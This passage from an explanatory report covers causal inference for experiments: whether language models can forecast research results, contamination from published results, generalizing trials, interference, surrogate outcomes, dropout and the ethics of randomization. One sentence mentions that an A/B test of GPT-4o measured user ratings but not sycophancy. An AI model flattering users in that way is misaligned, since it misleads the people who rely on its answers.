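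Lin and colleagues solved much of this problem by periodically running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the measured results to the predictor's prompt. In real training runs on new tasks, the resulting model's proposals improved standard language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text), compared with 0.007 for proposals from GPT-6-sol, a much stronger general model. The model had learned to propose changes that worked, but it needed a continuing supply of real experiments.

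*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured whether models choose good experiments, without asking them for explicit forecasts. On eight AI research tasks, each model decided which experiments to run and how to interpret the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert in less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Choosing well requires some ability to anticipate results, but the models also learned from each experiment before choosing the next. The score therefore doesn't distinguish good prediction from good use of feedback.

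### Published results in the training data

A model may appear to predict an experiment's result when it is recalling the published one. Researchers have tried several safeguards, but each can fail.

| Safeguard | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test on results published after the training data ends | The *Nature* study; Zheng and colleagues | Earlier drafts, talks and press reports |
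| Search the training data for the paper | Batistoni and colleagues | Summaries in other words |
| Ask the model to complete the original text | Persson and colleagues | Memory of a result without its wording |
| Remove close copies of the test cases from past results | Wang and colleagues | What the model learned in its original training |
| Keep the tasks secret | Jaffe and Sherburn | Similar problems elsewhere |

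The correlations in the *Nature* study remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so recall is unlikely to explain its main result. Chen and colleagues looked separately at papers from 2024, but this is a weaker check because economists often circulate drafts for years before a journal publishes them. Persson and colleagues gave their model the first four words of 300 headlines, and it never came close to reproducing the rest.

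Batistoni and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2, which its developers have released, and found text from the Swedish paper but not the Ghanaian one. OLMo 2 still did not reproduce the Swedish results, so a model trained on a paper's text won't necessarily recall its findings. The most accurate predictions came from models whose training data only their developers can inspect. GPT-4o predicted that the Swedish payment would raise vaccination by 4.2 points, which is closer to the published estimate for the whole trial than to the 4.7 points among the held-out participants. One version of Qwen3 predicted the Ghanaian effects with a typical error of 1.1 points. Because of noise in the trial, even perfect forecasts would normally have a much larger error. Recall is a plausible explanation in both cases, though a lucky guess is also possible.

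Batistoni and colleagues recommend registering a model's predictions before a trial begins, so that the model cannot be recalling the results. Researchers could also register a forecast of no effect and the pilot's own estimate, so that the trial tests whether the language model adds anything to them.

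## When does randomized data give the wrong answer?

Even a flawless trial gives only the average effect of an action as the researchers carried it out, for the people they enrolled, the outcome they measured and the period they covered. Researchers often call this result the ground truth when they use it to check a model's predictions, but applying it to other people, another outcome or a later year requires assumptions that randomization doesn't support. For example, as discussed earlier, the effect of offering a treatment differs from the effect of taking it, and OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o recorded users' ratings but not sycophancy.

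### Different people

Suppose only 20% of the patients in a trial of the treatment from the hospital example are severe cases, because severely ill patients struggle to attend appointments. The treatment raises recovery by 20 points among severe cases and by 10 among mild ones, so the trial correctly finds an average effect of 12 points among its participants. In the hospital, where half the patients are severe cases, the average effect is 15 points.

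If the trial recorded severity, an analyst can carry the result over:

effect in the new population = Σ τ(x) · P_new(X = x), summed over the values x.

Here τ(x) is the effect in the trial among people with features x, and P_new(X = x) is their share of the new population. The formula gives half of 20 plus half of 10, or 15 points.

With many features, it can be easier to weight the participants. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) explains how to do this by pooling the trial with a sample of the new population. Each participant with features x gets a weight of (1 − p(x))/p(x), where p(x) is the share of people with those features in the pooled data who were in the trial.

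| | In the trial | In a hospital sample | Weight of each trial patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Mild | 800 | 500 | 0.625 |

The analyst needs to know only the features of the hospital's patients, not their treatments or outcomes. But the standard error rises from about 2.7 points to 3.6, because the estimate now depends heavily on the 200 severe patients.

The method fails if the trial excluded a kind of patient, as in the earlier example with nobody over 60. It also fails if people with the same recorded features respond differently in the trial and the hospital. Suppose the trial's nurses monitored everyone closely, and the treatment works only half as well without that monitoring. The true effect in the hospital would be 7.5 points, but the formula would still give 15. Dahabreh and colleagues describe the assumption that this doesn't happen as strong and untestable.

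There is good evidence that randomized results from one site often fail to predict results at another, even after adjusting for recorded features. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. They used each site's data to predict the results at other sites, adjusting for features such as age, gender, education and political views. The prediction intervals contained the actual results less often than they should have, even though the laboratories followed the same procedures. Jin and colleagues also cite research on welfare-to-work programmes in which recorded features explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

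Reweighting can still change a conclusion. *Is it who you are or where you are?* (2021) compared three welfare-to-work experiments, GAIN, PI and NEWWS. PI looked the least effective at first, but NEWWS did once the paper weighted every site to the same mix of participants. However, PI's new estimate was very uncertain because few of its participants resembled that mix.

The most useful response to this problem is to predict how wrong the adjusted result might be. Jin and colleagues found that the unrecorded differences between sites were usually smaller than the recorded ones when measured on a suitable scale. Intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much narrower than intervals that allowed for the worst case. They warn that the pattern may not hold when sites differ by design, for example when one recruits students and another middle-aged people.

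The problem is even harder for decision rules learned from logs, which may also have hidden confounders. In *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) combine logs from several places to address both problems, but so far only proofs and numerical experiments support the method.

### People who affect one another

Suppose a holiday-rental site has 1,000 listings and 1,000 guests, each of whom will make one booking whatever the price. The site raises its fee on a random half of the listings. Some guests switch to the cheaper half, which gets 600 bookings while the more expensive half gets 400. The estimated effect of the higher fee is therefore a one-third drop in bookings. But raising the fee on every listing would have no effect on total bookings, because all 1,000 guests would still book.

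Statisticians call this interference, because one listing's outcome depends on the fees of others. A simple model of it is

Y = α + βZ + γρ,

where Z is 1 if a listing has the higher fee and ρ is the share of its competitors that have it. In the example, α is 1 booking, β is −0.4 and γ is +0.4. When chance assigns each listing separately, about half of every listing's competitors have the higher fee, so comparing the two groups gives β. A full roll-out also moves ρ from 0 to 1, so its effect is β + γ.

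In social networks, the two effects often have the same sign, and the experiment then understates the effect of a roll-out. If having a new feature leads people to write two more posts a week, and all their friends having it leads them to write one more, an ordinary test measures two extra posts, but a roll-out would produce three.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured the bias from interference between listings on Airbnb in March 2019. They sorted 2.6 million listings into clusters, each made up of listings that tended to attract the same guests. In a random quarter of the clusters, each listing was randomly assigned a higher or lower fee. In the rest, all listings in a cluster got the same randomly chosen fee. The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing in the first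 group and 0.277 in the second, so interference accounted for about 20% of the first estimate. The true share is probably larger, because guests could still compare listings in different clusters.

Randomizing by cluster removes only part of the error. In the model, if 80% of a listing's competitors are in its own cluster, the comparison gives β + 0.8γ. In the rental example, that is −0.08 bookings instead of −0.4, which is much closer to zero but still wrong. Clusters also reduce precision because they leave fewer independent assignments. Airbnb's cluster experiment had 1.96 million listings but fewer than 6,000 independent assignments.

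*Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) found in simulations that randomizing by cluster helps less when a market doesn't divide neatly into clusters. It proposes randomizing both buyers and sellers, and applying the change only when both are in the treatment group. This can't work for a tool that a seller either has or doesn't have. The other common remedy, according to *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021), is a switchback test, which turns the change on and off for the whole market at different times. Switchbacks suit markets that settle quickly, such as taxi rides. On Airbnb, a guest might see one fee on Monday and book under another on Thursday, so the first fee could affect a booking counted under the second.

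### Outcomes that take years

A government that wants to know whether job training raises employment over nine years can't usually wait nine years. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose predicting the slow outcome from early ones, called surrogates. The analyst first uses past records to estimate

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average long-term outcome Y among people with early outcomes s and features x. The analyst then calculates this index for everyone in the trial and compares its average between the arms.

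Suppose that, in past records, 70% of people who have a job after one year also have one after nine years, compared with 40% of the others. If job training raises one-year employment from 50% to 60%, the index rises from 55% to 58%, a predicted long-term gain of 3 percentage points.

This calculation requires surrogacy, which means that once the early outcomes and features are known, also knowing the treatment doesn't help predict the long-term outcome. This assumption fails if the training mostly leads to temporary jobs. If only 50% of the extra people in work still have a job after nine years, the true gain is 1 point. Early and late outcomes must also be related in the same way in the records as in the trial.

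Athey and colleagues tested the method on a randomized programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, and built the index with records from three other places. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Nine-year effect predicted by the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
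| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index was nearly right, while assuming that the early effect would last gave almost twice the true figure. But the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results. After one quarter, the index was far too low, though its standard error was only 0.3 points. The researchers suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked in past trials, which would help with programmes similar to those already in it.

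Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, applied the method to nine trials in poorer countries, with outcomes measured 5 to 20 years after treatment. The method underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. They suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound, but the method could still overestimate the effect in a new case, because it was only shown to underestimate on average.

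Heart medicine provides an example of an error in the other direction. An official at the NIH, the US medical research agency, recalls that research in the 1980s showed that heart-attack survivors with many skipped beats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed skipped beats, so they seemed likely to save lives, and an index built on skipped beats would have predicted fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 1,498 patients one of these drugs or a placebo, after checking that drug treatment could suppress their skipped beats. Within about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

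A surrogate can mislead even when the treatment's whole effect passes through it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden confounders may affect both early and late outcomes. For example, people with more free time use a website more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year, so estimates based on the records exaggerate how much an extra visit now increases later use. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the surrogate index meant to account for such confounders, but it requires further assumptions.

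### Effects that drift

An effect can also change after the trial ends. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. At Pinterest, a badge that drew attention to new activity raised daily use by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later, as the novelty wore off. On the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements were sometimes more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

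The participants thought that effects rarely change sign, and they cited an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix in which two weeks of data led to the same decision as two months in 95% of cases. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that, at this level of reliability, a company gains more from running many short tests than from waiting for long-term results. That is reasonable for routine changes, but two months is not very long. Facebook stopped using some of its measures of content quality, such as its clickbait filter, for a random group of users. Those users were more active after one month but less active after two years.

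Sometimes the population or the action in a trial differs from the one in later use. A one-week test includes everyone who visits a site daily but only about a quarter of those who visit once a month, so it gives too much weight to heavy users. Recommendation systems keep learning from new data, so users a year later see a different system from the one in the trial. A company can also make a surrogate unreliable by targeting it. If people who return after seven days have tended to stay for months, sending everyone a notification on the seventh day will raise the number who return that day without necessarily raising the number who stay for months.

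The best protection is to keep a small random group on the old version for a year or more. But those users miss any improvements, and companies usually make other changes during that time, so the comparison measures the combined effect of all the changes. Sigerson and colleagues still conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few are enough to show whether a surrogate can be trusted.

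### People who drop out

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but people can leave them for different reasons. Suppose a useless treatment goes to a random 500 of 1,000 patients. Half of each group are severe cases, and 40% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones recover with or without the treatment. Side effects cause 125 of the 250 severe patients to leave the treated group, and their outcomes are unknown. Of the 375 who remain, 250 recover, or 67%, compared with 60% of the untreated group, so the useless treatment appears to raise the recovery rate by 7 percentage points.

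The same thing happens in product tests. If a redesign annoys some users so much that they leave, average satisfaction among those who stay may rise.

Without further assumptions, the analyst can only give a range. If none of the 125 missing patients recovered, the treatment lowered the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, and if all of them did, it raised the rate by 15. Equal dropout in both arms is reassuring but doesn't rule out bias, because the sickest treated patients might leave because of the treatment while the healthiest untreated ones leave out of boredom. The best remedy, as with users who don't rate a chatbot, is to trace a random sample of those who left and give their outcomes extra weight.

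### When is it wrong to randomize?

Some experiments would be unethical even if they were informative. Weisenthal (2025) gives the example of tobacco in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, since researchers may not assign people to use it. Doctors also can't prescribe a drug just to see whether it works, except in a trial. Weisenthal argues that this is a major obstacle to training a language model to choose treatments, because the model can't learn by trial and error on patients, and records of ordinary care are subject to confounding.

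Medical ethics generally permits a trial when experts are genuinely uncertain which option is better. Even then, randomizing may not be worthwhile, for example if a mistake is irreversible or if too few cases could acceptably be randomized to measure anything. Randomizing is sometimes still possible in a limited form. If a programme has too few places, a lottery is a fair way to allocate them, and a court unwilling to release defendants at random might randomize only cases that judges consider borderline.

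Defenders of experiments reply that the alternative is often worse. An organization that gives everyone an untested treatment is also experimenting on them, but without a comparison group or a record of what it learns. The legal scholar Michelle Meyer calls objecting only to the test the "A/B illusion". The heart trial strongly supports her view. About 37 more patients died in the drug groups than the placebo death rate would predict. But doctors were already prescribing these drugs outside the trial. At the same death rates, the drugs would have caused about 48 extra deaths in ten months among every 1,000 similar patients, and nobody could have told that the drugs were responsible.

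This argument works best when an organization could legitimately have given either option to everyone, and is weaker when the experiment includes something nobody would otherwise do. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw, hiding some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another, to test whether emotions spread through the network. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

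The published results caused an outcry in 2014. The researchers had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent, and nobody had told the participants about the experiment or let them opt out. The journal later published an expression of concern, while noting that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human-subjects research. Testing whether a change makes people unhappier is different from choosing between two designs that are both meant to serve them, even if, as Facebook's defenders could say, the company already chose which posts people saw and the experiment only made that practice measurable. The measured effect was tiny, but that doesn't settle whether users should have had a choice.

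A company can ask for consent before testing anything that might affect people's health, mood or finances, though asking about every change of button colour would be pointless. It can also have someone outside the product team review the plan, and stop the test early if harm appears. Asking for consent makes the sample less representative, because people who agree may respond differently from people who refuse. To reduce this problem, Dahabreh and colleagues recommend recording the features of everyone eligible, including people who refuse, and weighting the participants to match that group. People who refuse to take part would still have to allow at least this use of their data.
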